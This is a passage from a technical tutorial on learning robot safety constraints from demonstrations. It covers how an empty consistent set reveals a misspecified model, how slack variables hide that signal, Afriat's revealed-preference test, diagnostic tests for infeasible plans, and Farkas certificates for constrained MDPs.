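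The local assumption also makes the feasibility check less sensitive. Suppose the person gets two requests for 1.5 metres and places the crate at 2 metres for the first and 1.8 metres for the second. Under the global assumption, no fixed rule fits, no matter how many stretches it forbids, because the second placement shows that a closer position was permitted during the first. Under the local assumption, a rule that forbids two narrow strips fits both placements, with one strip ending at 1.8 metres and the other at 2 metres.

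### What an empty consistent set refutes

The warehouse doors give an empty set under the global assumption. Write each hypothesis as the set of doors it forbids. Then task 1, in which the person took door C, leaves only {A, B}, and task 2, in which the person took door A, leaves only {B, C}:

$$\Theta_D=\big\{\{A,B\}\big\}\cap\big\{\{B,C\}\big\}=\varnothing.$$

This result does not depend on how a learner would choose between hypotheses or merge them. If the costs, the dynamics and the recordings are right, the hypothesis class and the demonstrator model cannot both be right, but the result doesn't show which is wrong. In the warehouse, the person did take the lowest-cost permitted door, and the hypothesis class was wrong because it could not represent the forklift. But suppose that there had been no forklift, that only door B was closed, and that the person went the long way round each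 time to talk to a colleague. The recordings would be identical and the set of fitting constraints would still be empty, but the class would contain the true rule and the demonstrator model would be false.

### When every state counts as both safe and unsafe

An empty consistent set $\Theta_D$ can mislead software that plans with the learned constraints. The queries for guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe states each add a requirement to the inverse problem, and the guarantee is considered proven if no constraint fits. When $\Theta_D$ is empty, no constraint ever fits, so every state is classified as both guaranteed safe and guaranteed unsafe.

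In the door example, the outcome depends on which query the planner uses. A planner that drives only through guaranteed-safe doors treats all three as open and takes the one on the best route, even if a forklift is standing in it. A planner that avoids guaranteed-unsafe doors treats all three as closed and reports that the trip is infeasible. The same modelling error can therefore produce a dangerous plan or no plan, and the dangerous plan comes without an infeasibility report that might prompt a diagnosis.

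The remedy is to solve the inverse problem once by itself, before any query, and to stop if it has no solution. In a bartending task for a robot arm, with 15 unknown constraint parameters, Chou and colleagues needed 17.2 seconds to fit a constraint and 16.4 seconds on average for a query about one state, so the extra check takes about as long as one query. The algorithm in their 2019 paper already fits a constraint before it extracts guaranteed states, so that step would reveal an empty consistent set, provided that the software treats the failure as a reason to stop. A programmer can also run both queries on any one state, and if both return a guarantee, the consistent set is empty.

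Assigning probabilities to constraints doesn't help when none of them fits the demonstrations. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), Chou, Ozay and Berenson give each consistent constraint its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of the consistent set. When the set is empty, this becomes zero divided by zero. A planner that checks paths against constraints drawn from the set then has nothing to check, so every path passes.

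The planner in the same paper treats an outcome as impossible if no constraint in the hypothesis class is consistent with both that outcome and the earlier data. The robot prepares contingency plans for two doubtful points, $x_A$ and $x_B$, on its intended path. No single box fits the earlier data if $x_A$ is safe and $x_B$ is unsafe, so the planner prepares no plan for that case. Chou and colleagues explicitly assume that no unmodelled obstacle appears during the run, and they let the robot replan on the spot if one does. If the robot does find that $x_A$ is safe and $x_B$ is unsafe, this refutes the one-box class, and a robot that relies only on prepared plans has none to follow.

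### Adding simple sets until a constraint fits

When the check fails, the learner can enlarge the class. In the 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues build a complicated forbidden region as a union of simple sets, in practice boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The learner starts with one box and solves the inverse problem. If no constraint fits, it adds a box and solves again, stopping at the first number of boxes that works. That number, $\underline N$, is a lower bound on $N^*$, the number of boxes needed to build the true region.

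Chou and colleagues tested this on a U-shaped obstacle made of three boxes, without giving the learner the number of boxes. After the second demonstration, two boxes could still fit the demonstrations, but they covered some safe space as well as the obstacle, and the learned guarantees became less accurate. The third demonstration ruled out any two-box fit. With three boxes, the class could represent the obstacle exactly and the false guarantees disappeared, but guarantees covered a smaller share of the space because a larger class leaves more possible constraints. Chou and colleagues had picked these demonstrations to be informative, and the learner needed more when demonstrations were chosen at random.

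A harder obstacle was shaped like a diagonal letter I. No finite number of upright boxes can reproduce a slanted edge, so every class the learner tried was misspecified. The smallest number of boxes that fitted was 3 after one demonstration, 5 after two, and 6 after three. (Each box had to measure at least 1.25 by 1.25; allowing smaller boxes could only lower these numbers or leave them unchanged.) The minimum was still 6 after the fourth demonstration, which therefore did not reveal that the six-box class was misspecified.

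The number of boxes stops rising once a constraint fits the data, so adding boxes can repair the fit without making the hypothesis class correct. Some failures can't be repaired with any number of boxes. The sampling method requires every demonstrated state to be safe and every lower-cost trajectory to contain at least one forbidden state. If every lower-cost trajectory contains a state that no demonstration visited, and boxes can be as small as necessary, the learner can meet both requirements by putting a tiny box around each such state. If some lower-cost trajectory runs entirely through states that demonstrators visited, all of its states must be safe, and no fixed set of forbidden states can explain why the demonstrator avoided it.

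The door example is a failure of the second sort. The person avoided door A in task 1 but went through it in task 2. The class already contains every combination of closed doors, so it needs a new kind of rule, one that depends on the forklift's position. A program that keeps adding boxes needs a limit on how many it can use, and a failure that persists at that limit suggests that the error isn't in the shape of the forbidden region.

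### The arm that touched an unmodelled box

A robot may encounter the evidence that refutes a hypothesis class only while it is working. In a 2020 experiment with a seven-jointed arm beside a storage rack, Chou and colleagues gave the learner two demonstrations and a class that modeled the forbidden region as one box, described by six numbers. The demonstrations showed that part of a shelf was forbidden but left its full extent uncertain. When asked to move from below the shelf to above it, the arm swung wide of the uncertain area and bumped into a second box, on the lower shelf, that its model did not include.

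The contact sensor showed only that some part of the gripper had hit something. The learner recorded that at least one of 300 sampled points on the gripper had to be forbidden, and marked the space the arm had already crossed as safe. No single box was consistent with all of the demonstrations, the free space and the contact. The learner then used two boxes, described by twelve numbers in total, and recomputed the possible constraints. It planned a path further from the rack, and this path reached the goal.

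| Method | Total joint movement (radians) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations and box-shaped constraints | 8.19 |
| Neither demonstrations nor box-shaped constraints | 18.24 |
| Optimistic planner, which assumed every untried move was free | 143.31 |

The optimistic planner in the middle row lacked the demonstrations and also ignored the fact that a blocked move makes its neighbours suspect, so its extra 10 radians of movement don't measure the value of the demonstrations alone. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of going from one box to two, because no run kept a one-box model after the collision. The experiment does show that the check can work during execution and that it reacts to the right event. When the demonstrations came from a person using a virtual-reality controller and were not quite optimal, the arm again hit the box, switched to a two-box model and reached the goal, with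 7.78 radians of movement.

Adding one contact measurement with 300 candidate points to the check took 30 minutes, because the solver had to consider which points were forbidden. In a separate quadrotor test, adding a laser range scan of 30,000 points, each labeled as free or occupied, took 1.4 seconds.

The two demonstrations were consistent with one box, so they did not show that the one-box hypothesis was wrong. The first evidence against it was the collision itself, which came too late to prevent the contact.

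### Why a fit proves little

Failure to find a constraint that fits the demonstrations is much stronger evidence against the model than success is for it, because a class too small to contain the true constraint can still fit them. Theorem 5.3 in the 2019 paper by Chou and colleagues shows that if the learner stops at fewer boxes than the true region needs, neither the guaranteed-safe set nor the guaranteed-unsafe set is certain to be correct.

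The proof uses an obstacle that requires two boxes to represent and a hypothesis class that allows only one. Suppose the demonstrations show that the points (1, 1) and (4, 4) are forbidden. Any axis-aligned box that contains both points also contains the whole square with those points as opposite corners, so the learner marks the square as guaranteed unsafe, including any safe space inside it. If a new task requires a route through that safe space, the planner will report that no route exists.

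The opposite error, in which the check passes although the class is wrong, is more dangerous. In the shelf example, a person asked to put a crate at 1.5 metres placed it at 2, and the learner inferred that the forbidden stretch ends at 2 metres. If the class allows only one stretch, everything beyond 2 metres is guaranteed safe. Suppose the true rule also forbids the shelf between 6 and 7 metres. The recording still fits the one-stretch class, so the check passes, and a robot asked to put a crate at 6.5 metres will do so with a guarantee of safety. The class fails the check only when a person answers a request for 6.5 metres by placing the crate at 7. The positions between 6 and 7 must then be forbidden while 2 metres is permitted, which takes two stretches.

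Starting with a larger class avoids the false guarantee that can lead to unsafe plans. A known upper limit on the number of boxes is enough, even if it is generous. But with few demonstrations, a larger class may leave no robust plan. For example, if two stretches are allowed and only the first placement has been demonstrated, the second stretch could be almost anywhere. The guaranteed-safe set then shrinks to the single position where the person put the crate, and hardly any new request has a robust plan.

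No set of demonstrations can prove that there are enough boxes, but Chou and colleagues note that $\underline N$ approaches the true number as demonstrations come to cover the space. This offers some reassurance if a factory robot has seen thousands of demonstrations, but very little if it has seen only two.

Theorem 5.3 also includes the claim that every box in a minimal fit touches the true forbidden region. The argument is that a box wholly in safe space would be unnecessary, so fewer boxes would have fitted. This appears to overlook cheaper trajectories that pass through both a forbidden state and a safe state that no demonstration visited. A box around the safe state rules out such a trajectory, so the learner may need that box even though it lies wholly in safe space. The claim does hold when each cheaper trajectory differs from permitted behaviour in only one state.

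A demonstrator model that allows too wide a range of behaviour can also make almost any constraint fit the demonstrations. In one example from Chou and colleagues, both the task cost and the constraint are uncertain. The weights on horizontal and vertical movement may be negative, which admits a demonstrator who wants to make the path as long as possible. Such a demonstrator would produce the recorded detours even with no obstacle present. A fit exists, but the guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe sets are both empty, so the learner cannot tell whether any state is safe. With another set of costs, which had 20 uncertain weights instead of two but all positive, the learner recovered the constraint exactly. The difference came from the range of behaviour each model allowed, not from its number of parameters.

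For some constraints, the solver's exact equations contain products of unknowns that are hard to handle, so Chou and colleagues replace these products with free variables. The simplified problem keeps every true solution but may add false ones. If it has no solution, neither does the exact problem, so a finding that no constraint fits the demonstrations remains valid. However, a constraint that fits the simplified problem may not fit the exact one.

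### How slack variables remove the signal

The usual repair for imperfect demonstrations uses slack variables to let the learned constraint allow some trajectories that score better than the demonstrations on the task objective, but as few as possible. In the 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues give each of these trajectories a yes-or-no variable that records whether the constraint rules it out. They added these variables for five human demonstrations with a robot arm so that a solution would exist.

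The difficulty is that the repair works just as well when the hypothesis class is wrong. In the warehouse, the constraint has to explain why the person avoided four more efficient trips, one each through A and B in task 1 and one each through B and C in task 2. It must still count the demonstrations as safe, so A and C must be open. The solver leaves two of the four trips unexplained and returns a constraint that forbids only B. This constraint passes the replay test, since the person used only A and C, and it always leaves a route. But it also allows the robot to drive through a door with a forklift in it.

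In the KKT version, Chou and colleagues turn complementary slackness and stationarity into penalties but still strictly require the demonstrations to be safe. The relaxed problem therefore has a solution whenever the class contains a constraint that all the demonstrations obey. Most classes contain one, if only because they include a forbidden region too small or too remote to matter. We can then no longer use an empty result to detect that no constraint in the class explains the demonstrator's choices.

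The amount of slack still gives some evidence of whether a constraint in the class fits. Leaving two of four cheaper trips unexplained is a much worse fit than leaving two of four thousand, and software can report the figure next to the constraint. Judging whether the slack is too large requires a model of how much an honest but imperfect demonstrator would produce. Chou and colleagues also note that nobody generally knows how a given excess in cost translates into violations of the KKT conditions. For the same reason, they cannot prove that the guarantees learned from imperfect demonstrations are correct, although in their experiments these mostly were.

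### The same test for shoppers and machines

Economists have a version of this check that is older and in one respect cleaner. They observe what a shopper buys at different prices and test whether any utility function, a numerical ranking of bundles of goods, could explain the purchases. Let $p_t$ be the prices on occasion t and $x_t$ the quantities bought. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function explains all the purchases (setting aside functions that are indifferent between everything) exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$ with

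$$u_s\le u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)\qquad\text{for all occasions } s \text{ and } t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and $\lambda_t$ is the multiplier on the shopper's budget, like those in the KKT conditions. A standard solver can check these inequalities.

For example, suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2 in the first week, and the shopper buys one apple and two loaves for 5. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and one loaf, again for 5. Each week the other week's bundle would have cost only 4. The inequalities become $u_2\le u_1-\lambda_1$ and $u_1\le u_2-\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0\le-\lambda_1-\lambda_2$, which is impossible for positive multipliers, so no utility function fits. The doors have the same structure, since in each task the person passes over a cheaper option that the other task shows to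 be available.

Afriat's theorem covers practically every utility function, so when an economist finds no solution, the problem must be the data or the assumption that the shopper maximises one fixed utility, not a class that was too small. A constraint learner that works with three boxes can't rule out that its class is too small. Afriat's test is just as one-sided, though. If any utility function fits, so does one that is continuous, increasing and concave, so purchases of this kind can never refute those properties on their own.

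Measurement errors can make a consistent shopper fail the test. One detector for this case allows a common error term Φ in every inequality. Let $y_t=x_t+w_t$ be the recorded quantities, with noise $w_t$ of known distribution, and let Φ* be the smallest Φ for which numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$ satisfy

$$u_s\le u_t+\lambda_t\big[p_t\cdot(y_s-y_t)+\Phi\big]\qquad\text{for all } s\neq t.$$

If the true purchases are consistent, substituting $x_t=y_t-w_t$ into Afriat's inequalities shows that the inequalities can be met with Φ equal to $M=\max_{s\neq t}\,p_t\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, so Φ* is at most M. The detector rejects consistency only if Φ* is above the 95th percentile of M, so it raises a false alarm for a consistent shopper at most 5% of the time.

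In the example with apples and loaves, Φ* is 1. If every recorded quantity has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the 5% threshold is about 6.2σ. The detector rejects consistency when σ is 0.1, since the threshold is then 0.62, but not when σ is 0.2, which raises the threshold to 1.24. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so an inconsistent shopper may pass. It also requires knowing the noise level in advance, because one fitted to the same purchases could be set high enough to explain them. A similar detector for constraints would compare the smallest possible slack with the distribution of slack expected from a correct class and a known level of demonstrator error, but that distribution is not yet known.

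Control engineers apply the same logic to models of machines. They call it model invalidation because data can contradict a model but never prove it. Suppose an engineer models a temperature deviation by $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+w_t$, where $a$ is between 0.85 and 0.95 and the disturbance $w_t$ is between -0.1 and 0.1. After a reading of 1.0, the next reading must be between 0.75 and 1.05. A reading of 1.2 would rule out every value of $a$ in the range, while a reading of 0.9 would rule out none. If the engineer had allowed disturbances of up to 0.4 in either direction, a reading of 1.2 would not rule out any value of $a$ either.

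## Ruling out causes other than a wrong model

A new task can have no plan even when the demonstrations pass the replay test and some constraint in the hypothesis class fits all of them. The planner may have given up too early. The demonstrations may leave too many constraints plausible, or the learner may have forbidden more than they required. The robot may move differently from the demonstrator, or the task may be unsafe. None of these involves an error in the hypothesis class or the demonstrator model, so an engineer should rule them out before concluding that either is wrong. The tests below start with the easiest, which only changes planner settings, and end with one that needs information from outside the learned constraints.

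### Planner failures

A planner may fail to find a plan even when one exists. In the experiment with the arm and the storage rack, Chou and colleagues planned on a graph of 5,000 arm positions. If a graph like that contains no route, a denser one still might. Optimisers that improve a trajectory in small steps can get stuck before they reach one that satisfies the constraints. Mixed-integer solvers can prove that no plan exists by splitting the problem into cases and eliminating every case, but not if they reach their time limit first.

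A person can check a proof of infeasibility without trusting the solver. Suppose a robot has to travel at least 10 metres in 8 seconds and cannot exceed 1 metre per second. Adding up the limits for the 8 seconds gives at most 8 metres, which contradicts the required 10. When all the requirements are linear, written $Ax\le b$, an infeasible problem always has a proof of this kind (Farkas' lemma). There are non-negative weights $y$ with

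$$A^{\top}y=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad b^{\top}y<0,$$

so the weighted requirements add up to the claim that zero is at most a negative number. The proof covers only the problem as stated. Given 10 seconds, the same robot arrives.

A planner's grid can also hide a route. Suppose the cells are half a metre wide and the planner treats a cell as blocked if an obstacle touches any part of it. A gap that runs from 0.1 to 0.9 metres then disappears, because obstacles touch both of the cells it overlaps. With cells of 0.25 metres, two free cells remain in the gap. Under this rule, halving the width of the planner's cells can open a route but never close one. By contrast, halving the width of the cells used for learning, as in the 2018 grid experiment by Chou and colleagues, enlarges the hypothesis class.

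To check whether the planner's settings caused the failure, one can lengthen the horizon (if the task has no real deadline), refine the planner's grid and restart the planner from other initial guesses. If a plan appears, the constraints were not the problem. Otherwise, the next step is to use a solver that can prove that no plan exists.

### Too many plausible constraints

When a wide range of constraints fits the demonstrations, there may be no plan that satisfies all of them, even if the true constraint allows many ways of doing the task. Chou and colleagues consider this normal in realistic settings, such as a robot arm working in a cluttered home, where the demonstrations would have to reveal the limits of every obstacle. The guaranteed-safe set may be tiny, or it may be split into separate pieces, with the start in one and the goal in another.

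To test for this, the engineer drops the demand for robustness and plans for each plausible constraint separately. If there are infinitely many, a single search can choose the constraint and the trajectory together:

$$\text{find }\theta\in\Theta_D\ \text{ and }\ \xi\ \text{ such that }\ \xi\in T(\theta),$$

where $T(\theta)$ is the set of trajectories that complete the new task and obey θ. If the search succeeds, at least one plausible constraint allows the task, and uncertainty about the constraint is at least part of the problem. If it provably fails, every plausible constraint rules the task out. Under strict inference, more demonstrations cannot help then, because they only remove constraints from the set.

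Avoiding only the states that are guaranteed unsafe can be too optimistic as a diagnostic test. Chou and colleagues suggest this approach as a fallback when the safe set is too small to plan in, and they claim only that the resulting trajectory is "not definitely unsafe". Suppose a corridor has two doors in a row, and all that is known is that exactly one is locked. Neither door is guaranteed to be locked, so this approach finds a route through both. No plausible constraint permits that route, so the joint search correctly finds no route.

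A further calculation measures how much the uncertainty matters. It finds the smallest violation probability at which a plan exists:

$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\min_{\xi}\ \Pr\big(\xi\notin T(\theta)\big).$$

The minimum is over trajectories that complete the task, and the probability is over the constraints in the consistent set. A value of 0 means a robust plan exists, ignoring constraints of probability zero. A value of 1 means no single plan has any chance of being permitted. A value between 0 and 1 indicates that the consistent set is too wide for this task. In the building where either the carpet or the inner door is off limits, with equal probability, the value is 0.5.

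Chou and colleagues made this calculation in 2020 for a simulated quadrotor that carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle. The constraint had seven unknown numbers, six for the obstacle and one for the control limit. A single demonstration left the obstacle's extent in one direction uncertain. The demonstration also showed that a squared control effort of 97.85 was safe, but the true limit could be anywhere up to 100. Hovering takes about 96.2 in their model (9.81 squared), so staying within 97.85 leaves little control effort for climbing.

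In the new task the quadrotor started lower and had 30 time steps to reach the goal. No plan could satisfy every plausible constraint in that time. The best plan climbed over every possible obstacle at the risk of exceeding the control limit. It satisfied 69.10% of the plausible constraints, which gives a violation probability of about 31%. The solver uses a simplified calculation that can only overstate this probability, so the true minimum may be lower.

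Chou and colleagues then drew true constraints at random from the consistent set and counted the violations before the quadrotor reached the goal.

| Planner | Treatment of the uncertainty | Violations per run (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-based | Satisfies as many plausible constraints as it can and switches plans after a violation | 0.54 ± 0.94 |
| Sampled constraints | Draws plausible constraints and enforces them all until no plan exists, then uses the last plan it found | 1.30 ± 1.36 |
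| Optimistic | Avoids only the guaranteed-unsafe states, plus a margin, and replans after a violation | 9.10 ± 4.65 |

The true constraint always came from the consistent set, so the hypothesis class was adequate and a wrong model cannot explain why there was no robust plan. This setup also favoured the belief-based planner, which assumed exactly the distribution that the test used. Of 500,000 simulated trials, 69.05% had no violation, almost the predicted share. This confirms the calculation for a correct class but doesn't show how the planner would do with a wrong one. The time limit also contributed to the lack of a robust plan. A slower climb takes less effort, so a longer horizon would be worth trying before collecting more demonstrations.

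A wide consistent set can raise the control cost of plans without making them impossible. In a simulated maze with five partly known obstacles, Chou and colleagues found a robust plan with a control cost of 6.29, while the belief-based planner averaged 1.28.

### What more demonstrations can change

The obvious remedy for a wide consistent set is to collect more demonstrations. Under strict inference, with a fixed hypothesis class and demonstrator model, this can never destroy a robust plan. Let D be the original demonstrations and D′ the same ones plus some new ones. A constraint fits D′ only if it fits every demonstration in it, including all of D, so

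$$\Theta_{D'}\subseteq\Theta_D.$$

If every constraint in the larger set marks a state as safe, then every constraint in the smaller set does too, so the guaranteed-safe set can only grow:

$$G_D=\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_D}S(\theta)\ \subseteq\ \bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_{D'}}S(\theta)=G_{D'}.$$

Chou and colleagues state this step as a lemma. The same argument applies to policies:

$$\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_D}\Pi(\theta)\ \subseteq\ \bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_{D'}}\Pi(\theta).$$

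Any policy that was a robust plan before the new demonstrations is still one afterwards.

Suppose a robust plan exists after ten demonstrations, but the planner proves that none exists after the eleventh, with the same task and dynamics. Either the inference was tolerant or the assumptions behind it changed, usually the class. The procedure that adds boxes until a constraint fits changes the class automatically. The argument also fails if the learner draws a fresh sample of lower-cost trajectories for each run, because it may drop conditions it imposed before.

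Tolerant inference can rule out a plan it previously allowed, even if the class stays the same. Suppose a learner forbids a door when most of the recorded trips detoured around it. After one trip through door A, the learner allows the door. After three more trips that detour around it, the learner forbids the door and rules out any plan that uses it. A strict learner with fixed doors would instead end up with an empty consistent set, which is a clearer warning.

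The result covers only robust plans. A learner that picks one constraint from the set may switch to another that rules out every policy. The smallest violation probability can also rise. Suppose three constraints are equally likely, the best plan satisfies two of them, and no plan satisfies the third together with either of the others. The smallest violation probability is then 1/3. If a new demonstration eliminates one of the two constraints that the plan satisfies, the probability rises to 1/2.

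If a robust plan appears as demonstrations accumulate, the earlier demonstrations were too few to support one. The constraint class may still be wrong, because the proof doesn't require it to contain the true constraint. The engineer also has to check that at least one constraint in the class is consistent with the demonstrations, because if none is, every policy counts as a robust plan.

### Constraints that forbid untried behaviour

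Kim and colleagues trace the tendency to forbid untried behaviour to the common practice of rewarding some randomness during policy training. The learner's policy then visits every reachable state with some probability, so the constraint that best separates its behaviour from the expert's forbids every state the expert never visited.

They examined the effect in a simulated maze with ten tasks. An ant-like robot had to get from the left side to a cell in the rightmost column. It could pass through walls but received a penalty of 1 for each step inside one. A network trained on one task learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed. Taking the maximum is the same operation as merging the prohibitions in the warehouse.

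One network trained on all ten tasks did much better. After a single round of constraint learning, the resulting policies matched the expert's reward and safety on every task, and further rounds approximately recovered the maze. The experiment compared only one task with ten, so it doesn't show how many would have been enough. The learner also had expert data for every task it was tested on.

For new tasks, Kim and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee that holds on average over tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The number of tasks it requires grows in proportion to

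$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_c|}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal F_c|$ is the number of candidate constraints, $T$ the length of a task, $\epsilon$ the permitted error and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. Halving the permitted error or doubling the task length therefore quadruples the number of tasks. The guarantee also assumes that every candidate constraint leaves at least one policy with no violations. Standing still may satisfy that assumption, so a robot shut in by spurious walls might show up in this framework as one with a low reward, without any report of infeasibility.

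We can test whether the learned constraint forbids too much by leaving out one demonstrated task, learning from the rest and planning the omitted task. If the demonstrator was safe and the dynamics are the same, a learned constraint that rules this task out must forbid too much. Repeating this for every task gives a failure rate. If the rate falls as tasks are added, the demonstrations probably weren't varied enough. A rate that stays high suggests a problem with the constraint class or the demonstrator model. If the learner can query the set of constraints consistent with the data, a quicker check is whether any of them would open the blocked route.

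### Constraints learned from a different body

A learned constraint may reflect the demonstrator's physical limits as well as the rules. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish the failure set from the backward reachable tube. The failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a tree. The tube also contains the states from which failure is inevitable, such as a car a metre from the tree but moving too fast to stop. The tube depends on the dynamics, so better brakes make it smaller.

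A demonstrator who never fails never enters the tube, because entering it means failing later. Avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube therefore produce the same behaviour, so safe demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the two. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' method recovers the tube. The learner starts without constraints and visits every state, while the expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ measure how often each of them visits state $s$, the best classifier for telling them apart gives the score

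$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

This score is infinite in every state the expert never visits, and those states are exactly the tube. Real experts also leave many safe states unvisited, so in practice the two kinds of excess can occur together.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that moves forward at a speed of 0.6 and has to avoid a round obstacle while a disturbance pushes it by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5, and the non-agile version by up to 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, but the non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1, which is too slow to resist the push, so its tube is larger. With about 200 start and goal pairs, the constraint learned for each car resembled that car's tube. For the agile car, the learned constraint was also close to the obstacle itself, which may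 be why the difference is easy to miss.

Braking distances show how this can make a task infeasible. A vehicle with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. Suppose the demonstrator drives a loaded truck that brakes at 2 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 25 metres, so the learner infers that driving at that speed within 25 metres of a wall is forbidden. A light robot that brakes at 5 m/s² needs only 10 metres. Its task is to pass a gate 16 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. The constraint learned from the truck allows at most 8 m/s there, so the planner reports that the task is infeasible, although the robot could stop with 6 metres to spare.

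In the reverse transfer, the truck uses a constraint learned from the light robot. If the truck starts 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, the constraint permits the starting state, but the truck cannot stop in time. A planner with the truck's real dynamics correctly reports that no plan exists.

Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusions by mathematical analysis. A constraint learned from a less agile system makes a more agile one too cautious and may even make the planning problem infeasible. They also expect a non-agile robot to be too cautious with a constraint from a moderately agile one, but this appears to be a mistake under their own definitions. A non-agile robot that avoids failure already stays out of its own tube, which contains the moderately agile robot's smaller tube, so the constraint does not restrict it any further.

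Each direction of transfer needs its own test. If the robot may be less agile than the demonstrator, the engineer plans the same task with the demonstrator's dynamics and checks whether the planner finds a plan. If the robot may be more agile, the engineer simulates an emergency stop from the blocked state. From the gate, the light robot spends its first 6 metres of braking in states that the truck's constraint forbids, then stops 6 metres from the wall. The constraint would permit a stationary robot at every position along the way, so only the speed was forbidden. This points to the truck's brakes as the cause, although a real speed limit near the wall would produce the same result.

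Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. In the braking example, this would give the light robot's 10-metre rule, because the result can't be less cautious than the constraint learned from the most agile demonstrator.

### Tasks that are unsafe

A task is unsafe if no policy can complete it within the true constraint. Learned constraints alone cannot show this, even if every member of the consistent set rules the task out, because a constraint class that is too small can mark safe space as guaranteed unsafe. The evidence has to come from hazards confirmed in another way, for example with a map, a load rating or a measurement.

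A partial list of hazards can be enough. Let $F^*$ be the true failure set and $F_0$ the part of it that has independent confirmation. Let $P(F)$ be the set of policies that complete the task without entering $F$. A policy that avoids all of $F^*$ also avoids $F_0$, so

$$F_0\subseteq F^*\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(F^*)\subseteq P(F_0).$$

If $P(F_0)$ is empty, so is $P(F^*)$, and the task is unsafe whatever the other rules are. The truck 20 metres from the wall is an example. The calculation uses the wall's position from the map and the deceleration from a brake test, but no demonstrations. Applying this criterion requires a proof of infeasibility and dynamics measured on the robot that will do the task.

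Even if some plan avoids all the known hazards, an unlisted hazard may still make the task unsafe. A completed run with the same kind of robot under the same conditions would be stronger evidence of safety, provided an independent check found no violations.

### The tests in order

More than one cause can be present, as with the quadrotor's time limit and its wide consistent set, so the remaining tests may still be worth running after one test finds a cause.

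| Cause | Test | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Planner failure | Lengthen the horizon, refine the planner's grid, change the solver, ask for a proof | A plan appears, or the solver cannot give a proof |
| Too many plausible constraints | Search for a constraint and a trajectory together, then compute the smallest violation probability | The search succeeds and the probability is between 0 and 1 |
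| Untried behaviour forbidden | Leave out each demonstrated task in turn and plan it with a constraint learned from the others | Some of these tasks have no plan, and fewer fail as the learner gets more varied tasks |
| Robot more agile than the demonstrator | Simulate an emergency stop from the blocked states | The robot stops safely, passing only through positions that the constraint permits at rest |
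| Robot less agile than the demonstrator | Plan the same task with the demonstrator's dynamics | A plan appears |
| Unsafe task | Plan around independently confirmed hazards only, with measured dynamics | The solver proves that there is no plan |

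## Finding which constraints conflict

Once a solver has proved that no plan exists, the engineer needs to find out which constraints are responsible. A planning problem can contain hundreds of constraints, and often only a few of them conflict. Isolating those few gives the engineer a short list to compare with the recordings.

### Planning as a linear program

For a constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, planning is a linear program. The unknowns are state-action frequencies: $\rho(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out the program. With budgets as upper limits, its conditions are

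$$\begin{aligned}\sum_a\rho(s',a)&=\beta(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a)&&\text{for every state } s',\\ \sum_{s,a}C_i(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)&\le d_i&&\text{for every constraint } i,\end{aligned}$$

and no frequency may be negative. Here $\beta(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The equation balances the books: visits to a state equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. The requirement to complete the task is one more linear condition, such as a lower limit on arrivals at the goal. Any frequencies that meet the conditions define a policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. In states the robot never visits, any action will do.

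Because every condition is linear, Farkas' lemma applies. The proof of infeasibility consists of a weight $\lambda_i\ge 0$ for each constraint and a number $V(s)$ for each state, with

$$V(s)\le\sum_i\lambda_iC_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a,\qquad \sum_s\beta(s)V(s)>\sum_i\lambda_id_i.$$

The left-hand condition makes $V(s)$ a lower bound on the weighted total cost of every policy that starts in s. The right-hand condition puts that bound above the weighted total of the budgets. A policy within every budget could not exceed that total, so no such policy exists. Checking this proof, called a Farkas certificate, takes one inequality per state-action pair and one more.

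Suppose the robot in the building with the carpet may dirty the carpet in at most 30% of runs and open the inner door in at most 30%. It must do at least one of these to reach the switch. With a weight of 1 on each constraint and no discounting, the weighted total is at least 1 for every policy that reaches the switch, but the limits add up to only 0.6. No such policy can therefore satisfy both constraints, but removing either constraint would make the task possible.

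*Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) introduces certificates of this kind for bounds on the probability of reaching given states. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends them to several requirements at once.

### The conflict between the doors

In the warehouse the robot makes a single decision, so the frequencies are the probabilities $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ of taking each door. The merged constraints become

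$$x_A+x_B+x_C=1,\qquad x_A\le0,\qquad x_B\le0,\qquad x_C\le0.$$

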